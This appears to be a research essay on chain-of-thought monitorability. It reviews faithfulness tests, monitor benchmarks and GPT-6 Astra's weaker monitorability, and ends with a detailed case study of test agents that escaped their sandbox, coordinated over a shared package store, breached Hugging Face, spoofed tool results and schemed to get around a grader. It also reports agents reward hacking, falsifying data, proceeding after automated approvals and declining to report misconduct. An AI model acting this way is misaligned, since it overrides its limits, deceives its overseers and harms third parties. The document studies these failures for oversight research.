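A simple precaution is to hide the chain of thought from the graders, the models that score an agent's work during training, but this is easy to get wrong. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which graders read the reasoning during part of recent OpenAI models' training. OpenAI concluded that this hadn't damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

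Hiding the reasoning removes the direct pressure, but indirect pressure remains. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so a habit that training rewards in answers may spread to the reasoning. If developers teach an agent never to mention a banned shortcut to users, it may also stop mentioning the shortcut in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues describe other indirect routes. For example, if researchers fix only the faults their monitor reveals, the tricks left for training to reward will be the ones the monitor can't detect.

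### How the 2023 predictions have fared

Habryka was right that training on results would improve performance a lot, and developers now rely on this training for the models inside their best agents. Christiano had expected a marginal gain.

Christiano more accurately predicted the form the improvement would take. Models trained this way reason in text, often at great length. Sheffield and colleagues observe that developers have added serial computation through longer text rather than deeper networks. The agent Baker and colleagues studied still broke its work into steps a weaker model could follow, even when it was cheating. Habryka had expected models to learn to break work into steps internally, but as of early 2025 they mostly hadn't.

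The prediction they shared also looks right. Models can now answer in one pass some questions that used to need written steps, so their written reasoning about those questions no longer has to be informative. Christiano's forecast that the advantage of written reasoning would grow is hard to score, because models have improved both with and without it, and the tests of filler tokens don't compare the two.

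Habryka's doubts about splitting tasks between calls that can't see the whole context have held up better than Christiano's estimate of even odds. Simple loops that keep a single history have since done roughly as well as many scaffolds that are more elaborate, and the map-reduce scaffold in Gringras's tests lost the answer options when it split up the questions. Habryka also tentatively guessed that models would write less readable code, but none of these studies measured readability.

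The evidence for Christiano's view is weaker for the newest models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, and nobody outside the company knows whether its design or its training is responsible. Methods like MONA and graders that can't see the reasoning might help if the cause is training, but they won't restore the model's need to write out its reasoning if the cause is greater depth.

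The same change could also weaken Roger's argument. He expected models to have fewer than 2,000 layers, which still seems right for ordinary transformers. But a 100-layer model that reasons in vectors would pass 2,000 steps on its 21st vector, before producing any text.

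## What monitoring tests show for single answers and for agent runs

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict the behaviour of interest from what it can read. Researchers measure it separately from faithfulness, which is how closely the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, because a monitor can catch a cheating agent even if the agent's written reasoning is partly false, as long as something in the text reveals the cheating.

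Most early tests asked a model a single question, as people would ask an oracle, and examined the reasoning behind its answer. Newer tests also cover agents that use tools over many steps. Comparing the two settings gives some idea of whether an outer loop makes a system easier to oversee.

### Measuring faithfulness and monitorability

Researchers can't directly read the computation inside a network, so they usually look for signs of unfaithfulness in what a model writes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes several such signs. Suppose a model answers yes both when asked whether the Rhine is longer than the Danube and when asked whether the Danube is longer than the Rhine. If it argues differently each time, it probably settled on the answer before finding the argument.

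*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard. It counts a written step as faithful only if the network's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) represent the step's content and that representation helps cause the output.

Monitorability is easier to measure, because testers often know what the model did and can check the monitor's results against it. The monitor's sensitivity is the share of misbehaviour it flags, and its specificity is the share of innocent cases it clears. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a score called g-mean², which is sensitivity times specificity. A monitor that flags 90% of misbehaviour and clears 80% of innocent cases scores 0.72. Flagging everything scores 0, and tossing a coin scores 0.25, so a score of 0.3 is barely better than guessing.

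Tests with hints need a correction, because a model may reach the hinted answer without help. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) calculates the smallest share of right answers that the hint must account for. If a model gets a question right in 20% of attempts without the hint and 80% with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of every 80 right answers, or 75%. A monitor that attributes 60% of the right answers to the hint then scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8. The maximum score is 1, but a monitor that attributes every right answer to the hint gets 1, so the score doesn't penalise false alarms.

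METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives an example of reasoning that is unfaithful but easy to monitor. A model gets a maths problem it can't solve, along with a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. It writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 by 2, works on the problem for a while, considers 16 plus 7, and answers 23. The model made up the dream, but anyone reading the text can see that it didn't get 23 by solving the problem.

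Li and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which the reasoning seems connected to the answer but the monitor still fails. They had an open model, DeepSeek-14B, look for security faults in computer code, and found a pattern in its activations that went with naming a fault. When they removed that pattern while the model worked, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the answer.

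They then asked a jury of three OpenAI models to grade the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Its grade was exactly right 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always giving the most common grade. Of the 34 incorrect analyses by the study's three open models, the jury marked only 4 as incorrect.

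In one of these cases, the jury unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's incorrect analysis that a null character in the middle of some text would make a program write past the end of its memory. This fault can't occur because a null character marks the end of a piece of text in the programming language C, and all the functions involved stop there.

Judging a security analysis is harder than noticing that an agent has skipped a test, so this result is weak evidence of how often monitors miss cheating. In a companion study with hints from an authority, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed, but a rule based only on the final answer did just as well. These experiments are small, and Li and colleagues' conclusion mostly follows from the definitions, because faithfulness concerns how the text relates to the network, while monitorability also depends on how good the monitor is.

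### Reasoning a task requires and reasoning out of habit

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour. The first is necessity, which means that the model can't do some tasks without writing out its reasoning. The second is propensity, the model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when a task doesn't require it.

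An agent probably needs to write out its reasoning to plan a takeover of a company's servers (necessity), but probably does so only out of habit when choosing between two versions of datelib (propensity). Developers could easily destroy the habit by accident, for example by penalising long answers, without making the agent any worse at its job. The need is harder to remove because a transformer can only carry out a limited number of steps in one pass.

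Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far depends on each. They also point out that even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, the incriminating part could still be missing. Some dangerous actions may also need hardly any reasoning; for example, an agent with permission to delete a hospital's backups can do it with one command.

Korbak and colleagues criticize faithfulness tests for not separating the two reasons and for mostly using simple questions. These limitations make the best-known experiments on unfaithful reasoning hard to apply to agents.

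### Hints in single questions

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested two models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to exam questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas*, 2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often made up a justification for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

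Other researchers got very different figures for the same DeepSeek model. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also used multiple-choice questions with hints. They compared R1, which had training in step-by-step reasoning, with an ordinary DeepSeek model, which described the hint's influence only 7% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a test by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles. The results for R1 were:

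| Test | How often R1 acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's exam questions | 39% |
| Chua and Evans' exam questions | 59% |
| Logic puzzles with harmful hints | 94.6% |
| Logic puzzles with helpful hints | under 2% |

The range is too wide for a single percentage to describe how faithful R1 is. The last row is the most worrying for a monitor, because a leaked answer key would presumably count as a helpful hint, and a monitor should look out for hints of that kind.

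*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a model can reason faithfully without mentioning the hint. Suppose the hint points to answer B, so the model considers B first, finds a good argument for it and stops. The written argument did lead to the answer, although it leaves out why the model started with B. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava compared several measures of faithfulness. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed because they didn't mention the hint passed the other measures.

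The objection seems right about faithfulness, but it doesn't help the monitor much. If a patient's opinion has pushed a model towards the wrong diagnosis, a doctor reading the model's sincere argument for that diagnosis still can't see the opinion's influence.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* accepts that hidden information can steer a model's choices while its written reasoning remains plausible, and that this could cause some harm. But, like Roger, it argues that a model can't carry out complex schemes this way. The hint experiments can't test that claim, because a model doesn't need to plan to use a hint that gives away the answer.

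### Clues that take work to use

METR tested that possibility in August 2025. It collected difficult maths problems with whole-number answers, kept those a model got wrong in all ten attempts, and then added a clue to the answer. If the model now got a problem right, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy clue might show a program that accepts only the right answer. A harder one was an exchange of emails in which the reader had to solve a riddle about a donkey eating pasta and then add 4. To measure how difficult a clue was, METR asked the model to use it to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first. It called a clue trivial if the model gave the right answer a probability of at least 99%, and said the clue required a chain of thought if the probability was at most 1%. The three kinds of clue METR copied from Anthropic's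 earlier tests were trivial for every model it tried.

METR also used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one required the model to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one required only that it write out every major step in working out the clue. The story about the dream passes the relaxed standard. Models often failed the strict standard even with hard clues. But in 21,272 runs where the clue required a chain of thought, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard.

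Another model, OpenAI's o3, then read the reasoning and the answer without seeing whether there had been a clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used one and cleared 96.2% of the honest runs. Even when the clues were trivial, it detected 99% of the runs that used them on average. The models in these tests left plenty of evidence in their reasoning, even when they gave a false account of it.

The test was easier than real monitoring in some ways. The models couldn't solve the problems without the clues, so a correct answer with no real solution in the text suggested that they had used a clue. A biased medical answer can be harder to detect because it can come with a good medical argument. METR also needed an unusual prompt to get the models to use the clues, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time.

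False alarms would also matter more in practice. If 10 of every 10,000 answers involved cheating, a monitor with these error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 380 honest answers, so only one alarm in 39 would be correct. This may be acceptable if a false alarm just means running the model again, but it is much less practical if an engineer has to review each alarm.

METR's result also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Models from 2025 needed a chain of thought to work out the harder clues, but a later model might work out some of them without one.

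### Monitoring an agent's reasoning and actions

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Monitorability*, a set of tests that covers both single questions and agents. A model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. The tests belong to three families. The measures in the table are those that *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) used for six of these tests:

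| Family | What the monitor has to find out | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the input influenced the model | A hint in a science question | A version of g-mean with a correction for how often the hint has an effect |
| Process | Which steps the model took | A maths problem that only certain theorems can solve | Sensitivity |
| Outcome-property | Whether the model's output has a particular property | Cheating on a coding task that has no honest solution | g-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity |

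OpenAI compared monitors that could read the chain of thought, the actions and final output, or all of these. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found the same pattern when it repeated the tests with newer models in September 2026. In an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor also missed far fewer cheats when it could read the reasoning.

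An agent's reasoning helps a monitor most when the action could be innocent. A command that deletes a company's database is incriminating by itself, but if the agent edits a failing test about an invoice date, the monitor needs the reasoning to tell whether the agent thought the test was out of date or just wanted all the tests to pass. OpenAI gives another example, deliberate underperformance, which looks just like a lack of ability from the actions alone.

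An agent also gives the monitor more to check than an oracle does. Without access to the reasoning, a monitor sees only an oracle's answer, but it sees every command an agent runs and the result, and can compare them with what the agent wrote. If an agent writes that all tests passed, the monitor can check the output of the test program. The loop makes this check possible even if the chain of thought is worthless.

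Agents are harder to test, though, because a tester needs enough examples of misbehaviour. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the only outcome-property dataset that OpenAI released openly, so Engels and colleagues had no examples to test the monitor on. OpenAI leaves out such results if they contain fewer than three examples of the behaviour, so some of the scores it reports may be based on only a few cases.

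Longer runs seem to help because they give a monitor more text in which to find something, but only if the text stays readable. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that agents secretly doing a second task were generally easier to monitor in longer runs. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra may write less readable reasoning in the later turns of a long task.

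### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. The system card gives the results for each kind of monitor:

| What the monitor could read | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Less monitorable at most lengths, though the gap narrows as the reasoning gets longer |
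| Actions and final output only | More monitorable |
| Everything | Less monitorable at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or nothing before it acted, and what it did write left out evidence the monitor needed. OpenAI thinks Astra has less need and less tendency to write its reasoning down, which weakens both of Korbak and colleagues' reasons for expecting a readable chain of thought.

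AISI measured part of the reduced need by having models answer competition maths problems immediately. Sol got half of the problems right when they would take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra did so when they would take a person 30.9 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. AISI also didn't have time to finish testing how well Astra can be monitored as an agent.

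Even with longer reasoning, Astra remained less monitorable in some tests of both single questions and actions. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion changed the distribution of Astra's answers, but Astra gave what looked like an independent medical reason in its chain of thought. The decline also persisted in a test of destructive actions.

The models' wording also caused some of the difference. On coding tasks that couldn't be done honestly, Sol tended to say openly that it was bypassing a restriction, while Astra often described the same kind of trick as ordinary reorganisation of the code. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate, but it makes monitoring harder.

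The improvement for monitors that saw only actions and outputs came partly from more informative answers. In two single-answer tests, the health questions and a set of science questions with coded hints, Astra's final answers mentioned the hint more often than Sol's did. Some of the other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol, and one came from Astra hiding confidential data less skilfully.

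OpenAI released Astra partly because other tests suggested that it misbehaves less. OpenAI had each model write the next turn in 54,218 real coding tasks from inside the company, and simulated the results of its tool calls. A monitor flagged 34 serious problems for Astra and 73 for Sol. This is encouraging, but the monitor may be worse at noticing Astra's problems. If the two models misbehaved equally often, the monitor caught Astra's problems less than half as often as Sol's. The monitorability tests show a decline, but it is hard to tell whether the decline is that large here.

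People outside OpenAI may have even less to monitor. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. A company that relied on those summaries to oversee its agent would often have only the agent's actions to check.

### What may have caused the change

The limit on steps in one pass raises the question of whether Astra's design is the cause. OpenAI has addressed this for a related property, controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about its chain of thought, such as writing it only in lower-case letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. OpenAI is quite confident that design changes did not cause this difference, and fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought by grading it. Astra's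 controllability rose during reinforcement learning.

In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that models can do more without a chain of thought if they predict text better after pre-training or have certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. They conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

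They call both measures, controllability and ability without written reasoning, imperfect proxies for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared 12 models and found that the link between controllability and monitorability varied with the instruction and the test. A model that can write its reasoning in lower case on request won't necessarily leave its misbehaviour out of that reasoning. Ability without written reasoning seems more important than controllability, because a model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning can reveal less without trying to hide anything.

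Astra can evade some monitors when testers tell it to. OpenAI found that Astra's successor is better at this in some tests, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### When reading the reasoning makes a monitor worse

AISI also found a case where a monitor did worse with access to the chain of thought, which usually helps. GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records from a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when given only the actions and 51% when also given the full reasoning.

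OpenAI's system card doesn't explain why this happened or give the number of records. The reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable, much as the jury in the security study accepted a plausible but impossible fault. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models, and AISI said this restriction made its tests less effective and harder to compare.

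A company could avoid some of this problem by running two monitors, one that checks only the actions and one that checks everything, and letting either raise an alarm. A violation would get through only if both monitors missed it, so the pair could miss at most 19% of the violations in AISI's exercise. Running both would take more computing power and produce more false alarms.

This result suggests that more text does not always help, but it comes from one monitor and one exercise. Exame also mentions other tests in which the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor watching actions had missed.

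In all these tests, models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Exame reports that OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected a test. In one test, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model. In the real Codex sessions that OpenAI examined, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. A monitor's test score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works in daily use.

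### Steering an agent by editing text

The argument for loops also depends on people being able to change what an agent does by changing its text, which they may not be able to do even when the text is readable.

For single answers, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* added mistakes to the model's chain of thought or reworded it, then let the model continue. On most tasks, the larger and more capable models had less faithful reasoning. The rewording tests suggested that the models weren't storing useful information in the exact phrasing. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) discusses similar experiments in which the conclusion often stayed the same.

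An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though, because the model may have ignored the edited text or may have read it and corrected the mistake.

Editing an agent's instructions can work much better. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where the internet seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

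Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a similar effect in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs. In another 20,000 runs, where the prompt described the harm that false data would cause, Astra never falsified any, compared with about 34 cases expected at the original rate.

Small changes to the text had large effects, but both experiments took place in simulations, which Astra may have recognised as such. Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning Apollo allowed. Apollo therefore doesn't treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

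Asking people for approval is a less certain safeguard than the written rule. In AISI's exercises, Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions. But it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, in some cases after recognising in its reasoning that they were automated. An outer loop that automatically replies "continue" could therefore defeat the purpose of asking.

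AISI and Apollo changed the instructions before the agent began. Neither changed a plan or a memory halfway through a task, as an overseer of the datelib update would want to do. To test this directly, a tester could let the agent choose version 2.3.1, pause it, and change the version in its plan to 3.0.0. The agent would then write the tool call itself, and the tester would compare what it installs with what it installs in unedited runs. If the agent installed 3.0.0 in 95 of 100 edited runs and 5 of 100 unedited ones, editing the plan would give the overseer strong control.

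The result might depend on what else the tester left in the history. If an earlier message still explained why 2.3.1 was the better choice, the agent might treat the edited plan as a mistake and change it back. The tester should try the edit with and without that message, and repeat it after 5, 50 and 500 steps, because a longer history contains more old text that could outweigh the edit.

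## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a test of readable loops

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote out what they were doing in their private reasoning and in messages to each other, but OpenAI didn't connect the agents to the attack until a week after it ended.

The incident tests the claim that readable reasoning gives people control over an agent. The claim holds only if the agent writes its reasoning down, someone reads it in time, and that person is able and willing to stop the run.

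### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security fault, which the agent has to use to retrieve a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and intended to seal each one off from the internet and from the others. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

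The agents could still fetch software from a shared package store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) of METR and Redwood Research reconstructed what followed, using records from 7 to 13 July that OpenAI gave them. About 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest.

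The attack grew out of the agents' mistaken belief that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that got a flag in the wrong way. They expected this check because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, but OpenAI wasn't running it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and they could have submitted the flags and got full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways around the check, and many hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face.

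| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message in the package store. |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the messages, and some forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the messages. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–7 July | Heavy traffic from agents makes the store fail. OpenAI rebuilds it, which wipes the messages, and restarts the tests. |
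| 8 July | Agents start a new message board in the rebuilt store. |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack. |
| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

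### Who was reading

The agents' reasoning was often blunt. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra". Another explained why it was carrying on: "task impossible, peers doing it". A monitor could have seen a problem here without decoding anything. But OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had focused on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research runs like this one.

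| Record | Who watched it during the attack | Who studied it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought and commands | Apparently nobody | OpenAI, then Wijk and colleagues from 29 July |
| Messages and files on the board | Apparently only other agents | OpenAI, which saved a copy on 20 July, then Wijk and colleagues |
| Network and account activity at OpenAI | Security software | OpenAI's responders |
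| Activity on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from ordinary system monitoring. Hugging Face contained the attack without access to any of the agents' reasoning and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, without knowing who was responsible. People therefore stopped the agents because of records of their actions, while the written reasoning mainly helped to explain the attack afterwards.

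OpenAI says that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company made this assessment after it knew what to look for, but it is plausible given how openly the agents described their plans in their reasoning.

An earlier alert might not have been enough, though. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network. People had read enough to stop the run, but they judged that they didn't need to, and it continued. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not grasp the significance of the messages in early July.

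### How much there was to read

Wijk and colleagues counted about 63,000 messages on the main board up to the end of 13 July, not including files. The board had then existed for about 121 hours. If a person needs 30 seconds to read a message, reading them all takes

63,000 × 30 seconds = 525 hours.

Keeping up would have taken between four and five people reading around the clock, or about 13 people working eight-hour shifts. Each message would probably have taken longer than thirty seconds to read. The first message on the board asked for help because a fault had "no consumer", meaning that nothing else in the program used the faulty output. Other agents often understood messages like this immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found them hard to interpret without a lot of context.

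Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. Suppose the average was 2 million tokens, a token is three quarters of a word, and a person reads 250 words a minute. Reading one transcript would take 100 hours, and reading all of them would take 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work. A language model could do it much faster. By the investigators' last visit, OpenAI let them process 400 million tokens a minute, enough to go through the whole set once in about seven minutes.

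Overseers don't have to read everything to notice that something is wrong. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Anyone who knew about the board could have read a dozen messages in six minutes and seen that agents meant to work alone were communicating. Finding the board by sampling transcripts would have been harder. If there were 20,000 agents, a random sample of 50 would have had only a 12% chance of including at least one of those 53. By the time 1,200 agents had used the board, the chance would have been about 95%, but the attack had already happened.

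An early warning therefore requires a program that reads every run, which also produces false alarms. At the 3.8% rate from METR's maths tests, the other 18,800 agents would have set off about 700 false alarms even if they had all behaved well. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take nearly 180 hours. A monitor at this scale needs a much lower false-alarm rate, or a way to rank alarms so that people see the most serious first.

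### What the records revealed about motive

Soon after the attack, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents were more interested in how the grader worked. They had a model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found the following motives, often several for the same agent:

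| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60% of the agents as motivated mainly by the grader, and about 30% as motivated mainly by solutions or other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a record of another agent's attempt might contain both a solution and clues about the grader.

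Investigators would have learned much less from records of actions alone. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but it still didn't know which model was behind them. A list of commands also couldn't have shown that the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI wasn't running. This is good evidence that written reasoning helps people understand an incident.

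The incident is weaker evidence about what caused the agents' behaviour. A direct test would be to tell the same agents that nobody will check how they got the flag, and see whether they still attack Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this test because OpenAI had blocked access to the main model, even for its own researchers. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to seven questions, none of them about how training had produced the behaviour.

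OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the course of training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it, and was rewarded for the result. So these agents, like commercial coding agents, fall short of Cotton-Barratt's standard even though their loop is readable.

### False entries in the transcripts

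An overseer can check an agent's claims against its recorded commands and results only if those records are accurate. In this case, agents had tampered with tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST".

All the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The agents were preparing to fool the automatic grader, and their reasoning contained few signs of trying to deceive people. But the same method could also have deceived people. If the agent that updated datelib had used it, the history might show that all 42 tests passed when the test program never ran.

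OpenAI's report says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may be describing different logs, but neither explains the discrepancy.

The chain of thought often revealed the tampering. After the "SPOOFTEST" result, for example, the agent wrote that the trick had worked. The agents showed no sign of falsifying their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read it. In this incident, the reasoning was in some ways a more reliable record than the list of actions. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might have treated it differently. A safer design would also record actions somewhere the agent can't reach, as Lu and Bengio's silent monitor would.

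### Whether written instructions steered the agents

ExploitGym's instructions clearly required agents to use only the intended fault and warned that any other method would fail. Agents discussed this rule at length, put enormous effort into getting around it, and broke it. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed that a model built for long tasks had also broken its instructions by posting to public GitHub.

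After the GitHub case, OpenAI began monitoring sequences of actions. The Hugging Face incident shows why this is useful, since one strange request to a package store could be a mistake, but hundreds of requests that respond to each other form a conversation. OpenAI's expanded monitoring now examines reasoning, individual tool actions and sequences of activity together.

Written instructions can still have a large effect. AISI found one when it explicitly ruled out internet access for Astra. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the scaffold and instructions from Codex, and the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. But it changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so its result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed.

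A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when tens of thousands of agents run at once. If 1,000 of them would otherwise break out, up to 10 still would. In July, one agent's first message attracted more than 50 others within a few hours. The Codex instructions might have stopped some of them from joining, but OpenAI's experiments measured a tendency to break into infrastructure, not the spread of a message board.

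Agents, like people, could also steer other agents by writing to them. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it directly or indirectly. Agents also persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the group. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated to end its run early, then agreed that the sacrifice was "rational".

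This complicates the case for agents whose goals and plans are text. If an overseer can change what an agent does by adding a sentence to its history, another agent may be able to do the same. On 13 July the agents began signing some messages cryptographically because anyone could post under another agent's name. OpenAI now plans to train its models to resist messages from unverified sources.

### What people need to oversee long runs

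Wijk and colleagues had far better conditions than someone overseeing a live run. They knew an attack had happened, they had six days at OpenAI, and they used about $400,000 of compute. They still depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to find and summarise the important passages, even though that model had taken part in the attack.

The reviewing model's summaries were often too favorable to the agents. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless description. The copy of the model that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy then wrote that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that either copy was lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if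 one had been.

A supervisor who reads only summaries would therefore need some way to check them against the original text. Even the investigators found this difficult. Their transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events. They also had to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them, and some transcripts had gaps. Future systems could keep complete transcripts that record the time of each action and the author of each message, which would make it much easier to check whether a summary is fair.

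Supervisors also can't count on agents to report each other. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered telling a person about the misconduct, and none of those agents did so. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it. Others raised concerns on the message board instead. Agents on the board did sometimes restrain each other. One asked whether it should email a dataset's owner through a compromised account, and another vetoed this as manipulation, but the same agents continued with the attack.

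Once a supervisor notices a problem, the rules should make stopping easy. On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets from one of OpenAI's own storage services and created an administrator account. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the run. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

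The new rule about pausing would probably have made the biggest difference on 27 June. The responders knew that the activity was real but didn't yet understand how serious it was, and the rule would have required them to pause the run anyway.

### What an oracle-only policy would have changed

If OpenAI had built and tested only oracles, this attack would not have happened. Staff could have given a model the faulty program, asked for a written solution and tried that solution on an isolated machine. The model would have had no access to the package store, the internet or other copies of itself. Many copies might still have proposed the same way to cheat, but they couldn't have pooled their discoveries over several days.

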